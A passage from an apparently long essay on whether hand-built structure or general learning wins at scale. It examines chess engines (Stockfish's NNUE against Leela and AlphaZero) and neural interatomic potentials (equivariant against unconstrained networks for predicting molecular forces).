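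Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero is another. Most practical problems, he argued, still require complicated combinations of such tools, where the details matter more than any one architecture. For evidence about broad intelligence, he would look at how complex broad systems turn out to be, and the human brain is the main example so far. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a more general form of this view, that intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general.

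Yudkowsky was closer to right on the narrower question of where a representation comes from. Computation could replace the Go knowledge that people had collected over centuries, and Wu's ablations found that the part worth keeping gave a modest benefit. Yudkowsky's remark that human accumulated skills are "crap" seems harder to defend after the ring attacks, since amateurs have a concept that the programs failed to learn from thousands of examples.

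Hanson was right that Go is a poor sample of the world's problems. The rules are exact and fit on a page, every game ends with an undisputed winner, and a program can generate as many new examples as its owner can pay for. These conditions remove the scarcity of data that makes built-in structure valuable. AlphaGo Zero's training procedure was general, but each run of it produces a network that plays only one game. That network is a specialised module, even though nobody designed it.

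One participant in the discussion of Hanson's reply proposed testing both positions by watching whether AI systems keep gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complicated. Yudkowsky later wrote that his own position had not gone far enough, because systems that generalise had needed so little architectural complexity.

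## Chess: hand-designed inputs against general networks

Chess engines come in two designs that have competed for years under published conditions. One searches very fast and evaluates each position with a small neural network whose inputs people designed. The other uses a large general network, which evaluates each position better but much more slowly, so the engine can search far fewer of them. Nearly all leading Go programs follow AlphaGo Zero's design, so chess offers a more direct contest between the two routes.

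### Fast search and slow judgement

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, uses alpha-beta search, which skips any line that cannot affect the final choice of move. Suppose Stockfish has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that a second move would let the opponent win its queen. It can ignore the opponent's other replies to the second move, because losing the queen already makes that move worse than the first. Until 2020, Stockfish scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that chess experts had written by hand.

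DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the AlphaGo Zero method to chess in 2017. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero reached the level of Stockfish 8 after four hours of training and then beat it in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so the result reflects differences in hardware as well as design. In 2018 volunteers began an open version of AlphaZero called Leela Chess Zero (Leela).

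*The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (cp4space, 2021) puts Stockfish with its old formula at about 100 million positions a second and Leela at 40,000. Adding a network to Stockfish cut its speed only to about 50 million, even though the network has over ten million weights.

### How NNUE makes a network cheap

The network is an NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented this type of network for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and programmers later adapted it for Stockfish. The version that cp4space describes works as follows.

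The engine first describes the position twice, once from the point of view of each king. Each description is a list of true-or-false statements, such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on f3". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and ten kinds of other piece (five for each side), there are 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 statements. One unused slot for each king square, apparently left over from shogi, brings the total to 41,024.

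At most 30 of these statements are true at once, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each statement i has its own column of 256 learned numbers, wᵢ, and the first layer of the network adds up the columns of the true statements:

a = b + Σ wᵢ,

where b is a fixed column that the network also learns. The two descriptions use the same columns and give two lists of 256 numbers. The network joins them, with the player to move first, limits every number to the range from 0 to 127, and passes the result through three much smaller layers. The output is a single score.

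Now suppose White's king is on e1 and White plays a knight from g1 to f3. In White's description one statement becomes false and another becomes true, and everything else stays as it was. The engine can therefore update the old sum:

a(new) = a(old) − w(king e1, knight g1) + w(king e1, knight f3).

The engine does the same for Black's description. A capture needs one more subtraction in each description. An ordinary move takes about a thousand additions, whereas multiplying both full lists by the table of weights would take about 21 million multiplications. When the search takes the move back, the engine reverses the update. Only a king move takes more work, because it changes every true statement in that king's own description, and the engine must add up as many as 30 columns again.

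The first layer has about 10.5 million weights and the later layers only about 17,500 in total, so nearly everything the network has learned is in the part the engine rarely has to recompute. The later layers must be fully calculated for each position, but they are small enough to run on an ordinary processor using small whole numbers. A graphics processor would help little, because it is fast when it can handle many positions together, and in alpha-beta search the next position to examine depends on the result just obtained.

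The choice of inputs reflects the opinion that a piece's worth depends on where the kings are. The 2021 network's inputs omit whether a king may still castle and whether a pawn has just moved two squares. These omissions are tolerable because the search applies the rules and will find most of what the network misses.

People chose the input statements, and training set the numbers in the columns. The first networks learned to predict the scores Stockfish's hand-written formula produced after a search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network then beat the formula by about 93 Elo in 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, taking 63 per cent of the points. With eight threads and twice the time, the gain was about 89 Elo.

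### What people took out of Stockfish and what they put in

According to its September 2020 release notes, Stockfish 12 could score a position with either a hand-written evaluation or a neural network, and it used the network by default. Later versions removed hand-written chess knowledge from one part of the program and added some to another.

| Release | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (2020) | – | First network, alongside the hand-written formula |
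| 14 (2021) | – | Revised king-relative inputs, 45,056 for each side |
| 16.1 (2024) | The hand-written formula | A second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided |
| 18 (2026) | – | Inputs for threats between pieces |
| 19 (2026) | Redundant threat inputs and the second network | Inputs for pairs of pawns |

Stockfish's development up to version 16.1 looks like a textbook case of Sutton's bitter lesson. Experts had spent years writing and tuning a formula from chess concepts, and a network trained on scored positions made it useless. Then the developers began to design features again. They describe the threat inputs, in a passage Pohl quotes in *Stockfish TI is coming*, as a subset of all pairs of pieces on particular squares. According to the Stockfish 18 release notes, these inputs let the engine detect more naturally which pieces are under threat.

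The old formula contained human opinions about how much a threat or a weak pawn was worth, whereas the new inputs indicate only that a threat exists. The network learns during training how much the threat is worth in combination with everything else. A larger network could compute the threats from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's network has to evaluate a position in about the time of a few thousand simple operations, so it helps to supply the threats directly.

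It is hard to say how much the inputs helped, because Stockfish 18 and 19 also changed other parts of the engine. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. Stockfish 19 removed some of the threat inputs as redundant and was stronger overall, so the developers' first guess about what to include was not exactly right.

Stockfish's training data also changed. Version 18 could draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions for version 19. Much of the chess knowledge in Stockfish's network therefore comes from a general network that learned by self-play, though people designed the compact form in which Stockfish stores it.

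Stockfish complicates Goyal and Bengio's idea that built-in structure is a substitute for training data, because it has plenty of data. Its hand-designed inputs mainly save computation during play, and that saving does not shrink as the training set grows. A faster processor wouldn't remove the advantage either, since it would let both kinds of engine examine more positions.

### Which design wins

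The best-known contest between engines, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), runs long games on powerful machines and ends each season with a 100-game final. Leela beat Stockfish in the finals of Season 15 in 2019 and Season 17 in early 2020. Stockfish won the next final still using its hand-written formula. Its developers added its network that summer, and it has won every season since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports twelve consecutive titles up to April 2026.

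Leela was usually the runner-up. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists Leela's scores in the finals of Seasons 23 to 28 as 41.5, 48, 48, 43, 41.5 and 42.5 points out of 100. In Season 29 Leela did not reach the final, where Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Another participant in that forum discussion noted that Leela had scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in the preceding league stage but, as Blass replied, they played only a small number of games there.

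The hardware does not explain Stockfish's lead. In the Season 26 final, Leela had two A100 data-centre graphics processors and 52 ordinary processor cores, according to the Leela Chess Zero project. From Season 28 it had eight newer RTX 5090 graphics processors, while Stockfish could use 512 threads on ordinary processors. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked other engine enthusiasts whether this was fair to Leela. Jonathan Rosenthal replied that the graphics processors are rated at about 4,600 watts in total, compared with 720 for Stockfish's processors, and that he could think of no measure by which the setup favoured Stockfish.

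Watts are a crude way to compare such different machines. A better test is to keep the hardware fixed and track how the engines' results change. In the same thread, Andrew Grant pointed out that Chess.com's championship had used the same machines for years, with two A100s for Leela and two server processors for its rivals. On that hardware, Leela fell from contending for first place to fifth in the rapid event, where each player has ten minutes plus three seconds a move, and lower still in faster games.

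The design with hand-designed inputs leads in recent championships even when its opponent has more expensive hardware, and its lead seems to be greatest when time is short. The lead would be even larger on a phone or an old laptop, because a large network runs very slowly without a graphics processor. Leela's best recent results come from long games on powerful graphics hardware.

A championship compares whole projects, including the work put into search. Stockfish's volunteers have tested changes to its search over roughly ten billion games, and Leela has never had anything like that amount of tuning. Leela still scores over 40 per cent of the points in a final while examining far fewer positions than Stockfish. Its judgement of a single position must be much better than that of Stockfish's network, or it would lose nearly every game. Stockfish's route currently produces the strongest player,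 but comparing the programs without search is a more informative test of intuition.

### Chess without search

For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in the positions for 50 milliseconds each. That gave about 15 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish around 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move in a separate pass and plays the best one, without searching through the opponent's replies.

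In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but 2,299 against other programs. Only the higher rating is at grandmaster level, though Lichess ratings aren't interchangeable with over-the-board ratings. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish tactical mistakes that people in a hurry overlook, and that people tend to resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win.

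The network has difficulty finishing games it is winning. In a completely won position, many moves receive almost the same score, close to 100 per cent, and the network carries no plan over from one move to the next, so it can drift between winning positions without getting closer to checkmate. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were clearly winning, so the published rating benefits slightly from search. The network also receives only the current position, so it cannot detect whether a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

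In the researchers' own tournament between programs, the new network was rated about 2,300. AlphaZero's network was rated roughly 1,850 when it chose moves by evaluating the resulting positions, and about 2,500 with 400 simulations of search. Stockfish, which supplied the new network's training data, was rated around 2,700 with its 50 milliseconds, so the network had learned much but not all of what Stockfish's search finds.

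This is not yet superhuman intuition by the standard used for Go, because a blitz rating is weak evidence of how the network would do against a grandmaster with two hours to think. As in Go, the network's intuition may still be better than a human's, since people look ahead even in blitz.

The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues had no chess-specific structure beyond the encoding of the board and the moves. Leela's developers, who had also moved from convolutions to transformers, built more into theirs. In their networks, each of the 64 squares is a separate element, and attention determines how much information each square takes from every other. Standard methods of encoding position in a transformer were designed for sentences, in which nearby words usually matter most. On a chessboard, a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be, yet a bishop can go from one to the other in a single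 move unless a pawn or another piece blocks the diagonal.

Leela uses a component called smolgen, which compresses the whole position into a short summary and uses it to adjust the strength of attention between every pair of squares. The developers gave the network a way to learn, with little computation, that the important connections between squares change from one position to another, rather than programming in how bishops move. In 2024 they reported that a transformer of this kind, BT4, was nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than their best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation. Leela was still using BT4 in the 2025 championship.

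Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers tested related designs in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Their network matched the playing strength of the one by Ruoss and colleagues with about a thirtieth of the computation, which they attribute in large part to a better representation of the relations between squares. They conclude that such domain-specific changes can remove much of the need for scale. The two networks also had different training data, so the factor of thirty does not measure the value of this representation alone. Still, chess is well understood and has almost unlimited data, and a fairly small amount of human thought about its geometry saved a lot of computation.

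Leela's smolgen and Stockfish's threat inputs both account for the fact that a piece's role depends on its relations to other pieces. Stockfish's developers list these relations in advance because their network is too small to learn them. Leela's developers designed only the mechanism by which the network learns them.

### Concepts that grandmasters had not seen

The argument for superhuman intuition depends on the network representing things people do not, because a strong network might judge positions using the same concepts as grandmasters, only more accurately. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for representations that people lack inside AlphaZero in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025).

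Their method treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, its search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activity, a long list of numbers z, for positions along the preferred line and along a rejected one. They then looked for a list of weights v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that

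v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

along the two lines. If one such v works for many positions, it may stand for a consideration that guides AlphaZero's choice, such as a plan that pays off several moves later. Nobody has to name the consideration first.

Most directions found this way will be accidents or things every strong player knows, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and kept the concept only if this student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Second, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games. They kept a concept only if the main patterns in the activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from human games.

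Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, then tried new positions for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though by very different amounts.

Each player solved only a few dozen positions and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles in the last round. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style of play rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. The improvement is still interesting because these players already knew roughly as much about chess as anyone alive, and most of them had trained with engines for years.

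If the result holds up, it supports the general route in one respect. AlphaZero's designers could not have built in these concepts, since the best human players did not have them. AlphaZero learned them through self-play and stored them in a form that another network could learn from examples.

The AlphaZero study gives much weaker support to the idea of representations that human brains cannot have. A grandmaster who improves after a handful of examples was evidently capable of representing the concept but had never encountered it. The method also favours learnable concepts, because the first filter discards whatever a weaker network cannot learn from examples, and the test with grandmasters can only confirm what people are able to learn. If AlphaZero uses a concept that no person could learn, the grandmasters would have failed its puzzles both before and after seeing the examples, and the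 researchers could not have distinguished it from a meaningless one.

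## Forces between atoms: symmetry built in or learned

Built-in structure should work well for molecules if Rezende is right that the bitter lesson applies less where people can state what they know in mathematics. Physicists know exactly how energy and forces behave when a molecule rotates. Each training example also needs a quantum calculation, which takes a lot of computation. Most of the networks that chemists use enforce the known symmetries, but recent tests have given conflicting results about whether this is necessary.

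### Predicting forces from positions

The input is a list of atoms, each with its chemical element and three coordinates. The network must predict the energy E of the whole arrangement and the force on every atom, meaning the direction and strength of the pull on it. A short formula links the two:

fᵢ = −∂E/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the position of atom i. If moving an atom slightly to the left lowers the energy, the force on it points left. Researchers can let the atoms follow the forces until the forces vanish, which gives a stable shape. They can also move the atoms in tiny steps to simulate how a material behaves over time.

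Chemists usually calculate energies and forces with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum method. Elhag, Raja and colleagues note in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) that DFT's computing time typically grows with the cube of the system's size, so ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long. A simulation must recalculate the forces at every step, which limits DFT to small systems and short times.

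No human has a fast intuition for the forces between atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential, a network trained on density functional theory (DFT) results, predicts them in one pass, orders of magnitude faster than DFT. It inherits DFT's errors, so its advantage over a patient chemist with a DFT program is speed.

The energy stays the same if the whole molecule moves, turns or is reflected, or if two atoms of the same element swap places in the list of atoms. The forces turn with the molecule. Nearly all current designs build in two of these symmetries. They use only the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours, so moving the molecule changes nothing, and they add up the neighbours' contributions, so the order of the list doesn't matter. Researchers disagree mostly about whether rotational symmetry should also be built in or learned.

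### Ways to build rotation in

Most of these potentials are message-passing networks, which store a list of numbers for each atom and repeatedly update it with information from the surrounding atoms. Designers have found several ways to ensure that when the atoms are rotated, the predicted forces rotate with them.

The simplest way to build in rotational symmetry is to give the network only distances and angles, which do not change when the molecule turns. GemNet-OC, a widely used design, combines distances with the angles between neighbouring links and the twist along chains of four atoms.

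A different design, EGNN, also gives each atom arrows, or vectors. In simplified form, an atom's arrow is

vᵢ = Σⱼ φ(dᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j and φ is a function that the network learns. Suppose a rotation R turns the molecule. The distances stay the same and every difference xⱼ − xᵢ becomes R(xⱼ − xᵢ), so the sum becomes Rvᵢ. The arrow turns with the molecule whatever φ is, even before training.

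Arrows can cancel, however. If an atom has two identical neighbours on opposite sides, their arrows add up to zero whichever way the line through the three atoms runs, so the atom's arrow can't record the line's direction. Higher-order tensors solve this by recording finer angular patterns. A plain number has order 0 and an arrow has order 1. A pattern of order 2 treats opposite directions as the same, so it can record the line. eSEN, one of the most accurate designs, uses order 2 and above.

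This precision takes a lot of computation. When such features are combined in the straightforward way, the computation grows with the sixth power of the highest order, according to Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*. eSEN avoids much of this computation by rotating each pair of atoms into a standard alignment before combining their features.

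### Teaching rotation from examples

An unconstrained network receives the raw relative positions and has to learn how rotating a molecule changes the forces. With data augmentation, researchers rotate each training molecule at random and rotate its forces in the same way. They can also add a symmetry penalty, an extra term in the training objective that measures the network's errors on several rotated copies of the same molecule. After training, they can feed the network rotated copies, rotate its predictions back and average them. This reduces the remaining asymmetry but requires more passes through the network.

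How many copies would a network need? Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, made a rough estimate by assuming that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.)

| Symmetry | Copies needed for each structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
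| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Translation of a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Translation in open space | infinitely many |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

For rotation, they imagined an atom 4 Å from the centre. It can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 Å², which fits about 20,000 patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å. The estimate is probably low, because the rest of the structure can still rotate around the line from the centre to that atom. Counting those rotations at the same spacing would multiply the total by about 250, giving roughly five million. But a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so it provides much of this variety without augmentation.

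Either number is tiny compared with 30!, which is more cases than any dataset could cover. This explains why designers who don't build in rotational symmetry still build in symmetry under translation and reordering. They leave only rotation to be learned, because training data can realistically cover it.

### Rigid bodies: an advantage that stays the same

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared two networks on simulated collisions between rigid bodies. One was a standard transformer, and the other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has the same basic design but builds in symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections. Each scene contained three to ten bodies, described by thousands of small triangles. The networks received the scene at two moments and had to predict it at a third.

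Both networks were also built to ignore the order of the triangles, and their output layers moved each object as a rigid whole. The comparison therefore isolated spatial symmetry fairly well, but neither network learned physics entirely from data.

In one of two series of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues held the training computation fixed and varied the number of different examples. With few examples, the equivariant network was much better than the standard transformer. Data augmentation closed the gap when the standard transformer could make thousands of passes over the examples. These results are consistent with the idea that built-in structure replaces data.

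In the other series, they gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant network had about half the error of the standard transformer at every budget. Error fell as a power of computation for both, with exponents of 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the standard one. The uncertainties overlap, so there was no clear change in the advantage as computation increased. Augmentation didn't help here, because a network that sees every example only once already gets fresh data at each step.

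At an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times the computation (2 to the power 1/0.268) to halve its error and catch up with the equivariant network. But the budgets count theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant implementation used the hardware less efficiently, so most of the saving might disappear on a real machine until somebody writes faster code.

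### Molecules: an advantage that grows

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect for molecules. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on 34 million neutral molecules from the Open Molecules dataset, showing each molecule once. For each kind they varied the size of the network and recorded the lowest error it reached at each computing budget C. They fitted these errors with

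L(C) = L∞ + F·C^(−γ),

where L combines the energy and force errors, L∞ is an error that no amount of computation removes, and γ is the scaling exponent.

With L∞ set to zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computation. The last column of the table is calculated from that formula.

| Network | How it describes geometry | Exponent γ | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
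| Plain message passing | Raw relative positions, rotation not enforced | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | under 6 times |

Cutting the error to a tenth would take about 300 times the computation for eSEN and about 11 million times for the plain network. In the rigid-body study the equivariant network started ahead, but here it also improves faster, so the plain network falls further behind as computation grows. If this held generally, it would contradict Sutton's lesson in a domain where computation is the most plentiful resource.

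Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted the curves against hours of training on identical graphics processors. The slopes again steepened from the plain network to the high-order one, so slow code doesn't account for the result. Within eSEN, raising the highest tensor order from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent.

Putting more emphasis on symmetry in training did not help the plain network catch up in two tests. In the first, the researchers added a penalty that scored five rotated copies of every molecule as well as the original. Each step took about six times as much computation, and the slope against computation did not change. In the second, they used only 1 per cent of the molecules and repeated them a hundred times. The plain network eventually overfitted. Augmentation brought its exponent back to about 0.14 but no higher, while eSEN kept its steeper slope.

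EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The amount of symmetry cannot account for these differences, so how richly each network describes an atom's surroundings must also matter. GemNet-OC, which uses only distances and angles, improves faster than EGNN, which uses vectors. The plain network was also at a disadvantage because adding layers made it worse, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to about 12 to 16 layers.

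The study was at academic scale, with networks that fit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor. The comparison leaves out standard transformers, the architecture that general methods normally use, because they were unstable in training. It also sets L∞, the irreducible error, near zero. If L∞ were higher, the curves would eventually flatten, and halving the error would take more than the study estimates. A separate fit over model and data size found L∞ close to zero, which supports the assumption within the range tested. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh have no theory that explains why the exponents change. Rotational symmetry removes only three degrees of freedom from a molecule that has about three for every atom, which seems far too few to explain the change.

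### An unconstrained network among the leaders

Bigi and colleagues present evidence for the opposite conclusion. Their network, PET, is a standard transformer that takes each link between an atom and a neighbour as a token. It learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. The largest version has 730 million parameters and was trained on three large collections of DFT calculations on materials.

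Matbench Discovery is a public benchmark in which a network must predict which candidate crystals are stable. Bigi and colleagues compared PET with the best openly available models then on its leaderboard. PET and eSEN both classified 97.7 per cent of the candidates correctly. PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925 on F1, which combines the share of stable crystals a model finds with the share of its picks that are stable. PET had the lowest error in thermal conductivity, at 0.119, compared with 0.125 for NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN, and it tied for the lowest error in the positions of atoms after the structure settled.

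These are the scores after averaging predictions over a grid of rotations. Without averaging, PET still classified 97.5 per cent correctly and its conductivity error did not change, but its error in atomic positions rose from 0.060 to 0.070. So the learned symmetry was good enough for most of the benchmark but slightly deficient for atomic positions.

On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules and fragments of biological ones, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. For example, its average force error on drug-like molecules from PubChem was 3.53 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å), compared with 4.21 for eSEN. Its force errors were higher on water and on amino acids surrounded by water. PET trained for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, although Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the total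 computation was similar.

The small version of PET had higher force errors than the small version of eSEN on six of the seven SPICE test sets, so the order reversed as the networks grew. The scaling curves of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh would instead lead one to expect eSEN's lead to grow. Two sizes are too few for a scaling law, but someone who believes in the bitter lesson would predict this reversal.

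Bigi and colleagues also trained PET on 140 million structures from Open Molecules. Its large energy-conserving version had an average force error of 7.1 meV/Å on the public validation set, and they believe it would have improved with more training than their graphics processors allowed.

Learning rotational symmetry makes the first round of training longer, but it may not lengthen later rounds. After pre-training on a large set of materials, PET adapted to a much smaller dataset in less than a twentieth of the passes it needed to learn that dataset from scratch, with half the error. Bigi and colleagues suspect that the network keeps the symmetry it has already learned.

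### Where energy conservation still matters

Besides rotational symmetry, designers can drop the requirement that forces conserve energy. A network can output forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of its predicted energy. This makes it two to three times faster, but the forces are then not guaranteed to correspond to any energy. True forces do no net work on an atom that moves around a closed loop, but directly predicted forces might, and the simulated material could then heat up without any source of heat.

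This rule has no simple form of data augmentation. For 30 atoms, it requires the 8,010 off-diagonal entries in a 90-by-90 table of derivatives to match in pairs, and checking them during training takes too much computation. A network that predicts forces directly can only learn the rule approximately, from similar structures in its data.

Bigi and colleagues found that direct forces often have equal or lower errors on test sets but do worse in practical calculations. PET's conductivity error rose from 0.119 to 0.197 with direct forces, even after averaging over rotations. Its average error in the shear modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists changing shape, rose from 8.7 to 23.0 gigapascals. The researchers also let about 257,000 crystals settle into stable shapes. With energy-conserving forces, 70 per cent kept their original symmetry by a strict test, compared with 16 per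 cent for direct forces. By a looser test the figures were 88 and 81 per cent, so most of the distortions were very small.

They recommend pre-training with direct forces, which takes less compute, and then switching to energy-conserving forces. They used this method to train the PET that scored so well on Matbench Discovery. That network is therefore only partly "unconstrained", since its design enforces energy conservation and symmetry under translation and reordering of atoms, and it learns only rotation and inversion symmetry from data.

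Exact symmetry can also be inconvenient. At low temperatures, titanium's body-centred cubic crystal form is unstable, and a slight disturbance is enough to change it. An equivariant network predicts exactly zero force on the atoms, because the crystal's symmetry favours no direction, so the simulated crystal keeps that form. The small asymmetries in PET's predictions push it towards a more stable structure, which may suit a researcher searching for stable materials. A researcher studying the original form has to constrain the simulation to preserve its symmetry.

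### When a built-in description leaves something out

Energy is a simple target because it does not change when a molecule rotates. Other properties change in more complicated ways, and Abbott and colleagues found a way that built-in structure can fail when predicting them.

When an atom has six identical neighbours (above, below, left, right, in front and behind), the arrows to the neighbours cancel, and so do all angular patterns of orders 2 and 3. Order 4 is the first that does not cancel. A network that keeps only orders up to 3 to save computation cannot distinguish this arrangement from a uniform shell. It cannot recover the missing information by multiplying its features together, because they are all zero.

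In gold crystals, each atom's surroundings are close to this arrangement. Abbott and colleagues trained networks to predict parts of the Hamiltonian, the table of numbers that determines how the electrons behave. They used one structure of 64 atoms for training and 99 others for testing, and the targets had orders up to 6. When its chosen orders made a target impossible to represent, MACE, a well-known equivariant network, could not fit even the training data. When it could represent a target only by multiplying lower-order features, it often did no better on new structures than predicting zero. PET learned all the orders, except that one small version failed on the highest until the researchers gave each target its own output module.

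Even a small MACE worked well when it included all the necessary orders, so equivariant networks can learn the task. But a designer who builds in a description of the geometry has to decide how detailed to make it, and may leave out something that matters. The smallest PET also ran 1.7 times as fast as a MACE of the same size that included all the necessary orders.

PET also had difficulty with complicated targets. When it predicted how electrons are distributed around atoms, the error from handling rotations imperfectly grew with angular order. For orders 3 and 4, this rotation error was at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in the largest network. In predictions for nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to determine molecular structures, averaging several separately trained networks reduced the rotation error roughly in proportion to one over the square root of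 their number. Eight networks would cut it to about a third but would require nearly eight times the computation.

A learned symmetry can fail on unfamiliar molecules. Abbott and colleagues predicted the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules. These spectra record how a molecule absorbs or scatters light as it vibrates. The average agreement with DFT was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But for one fluorinated molecule, agreement on the Raman spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation.

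Averaging over orientations brought that spectrum no closer to DFT. The worst predictions were mostly for kinds of chemistry that the training data hardly covered, and Abbott and colleagues conclude that the broken symmetry was probably a symptom of poor coverage. An equivariant network would give the same answer for such a molecule in every orientation, but that answer could still be wrong.

### How quickly networks learn rotation

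A team at the biotechnology company Genentech measured how much of a network's error comes from imperfect symmetry. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, rotated a molecule, obtained a prediction and turned it back, then repeated this with other rotations. A perfectly equivariant network would give the same result every time. For the squared error used in training, the total splits exactly into two parts:

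total error = error of the averaged prediction + spread around that average.

The spread is the part of the total due to imperfect symmetry. In three molecular tasks, its share fell to about 2 per cent or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which can take only minutes. The speed hardly depended on the size of the network or dataset. Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to rotation being much easier to learn than the chemistry.

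For force prediction the share fell to 0.1 per cent. With only 500 molecules, shown one at a time, the drop came during the fourth pass, after roughly 2,000 examples. This is far fewer than the 20,000 copies that Bigi and colleagues estimated for one structure, but the network, EScAIP, had a large advantage because its internal layers use only features that rotation leaves unchanged. Only its output layer has to learn the symmetry. For that layer to be equivariant, its three lists of weights, one for each direction in space, must become equal.

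The other two tasks are better evidence, because their networks had no such help. The network that generates protein backbones reached a low overall share, but its share at the worst stage was still about 6 per cent after a million steps. The other network reconstructs molecules from blurred three-dimensional images. Its share dropped from 80 per cent to about 2, then rose to between 5 and 10 as the rest of its error kept falling. Although this network's outputs were nearly symmetric, Shen and colleagues found that its internal representations of two orientations of the same molecule were only slightly more alike than those of two different molecules (0.64 against 0.58 on a similarity scale).

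Elhag and colleagues tried to train the symmetry into a model's internal representation. Their transformer, TransIP, uses one token for each atom. During training, a small helper network learns to predict how the transformer's representation should change when the molecule is rotated, and a penalty pushes the predicted and actual changes to agree. After five passes over a million molecules, TransIP had a force error of 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 meV/Å for the same transformer with ordinary augmentation. The augmented version got worse as it was made larger, which suggests that it trained badly, so the comparison probably overstates the weakness of augmentation.

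With longer training on four million molecules, the largest TransIP had a force error of 14.7 meV/Å, compared with 11.1 for the small energy-conserving eSEN and 6.78 for the medium eSEN. Its performance is comparable only to that of the small equivariant networks, though Elhag and colleagues call it comparable to the best. TransIP was faster, at about 25,000 atoms a second against 15,000 for the small eSEN. In the longer runs, the transformer also received the distances between atoms as input, so some of the rotational structure was built in.

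### Why the studies disagree

Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as a replacement for data. If that is right, its advantage should shrink as training grows. Brehmer and colleagues found that the advantage in computation stayed constant, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that it grew, and the results of Bigi and colleagues suggest that it disappears.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of unconstrained network. The exponent of 0.142 belongs to a plain message-passing network that could not benefit from extra layers. PET uses a transformer to compare all the links around an atom, which gives it a much richer description of the surroundings. A network redesign that added no knowledge of Go raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by over a thousand Elo points, and a similar change could plausibly alter an exponent for molecules. The plain network's exponent should therefore not be used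 to represent unconstrained networks in general.

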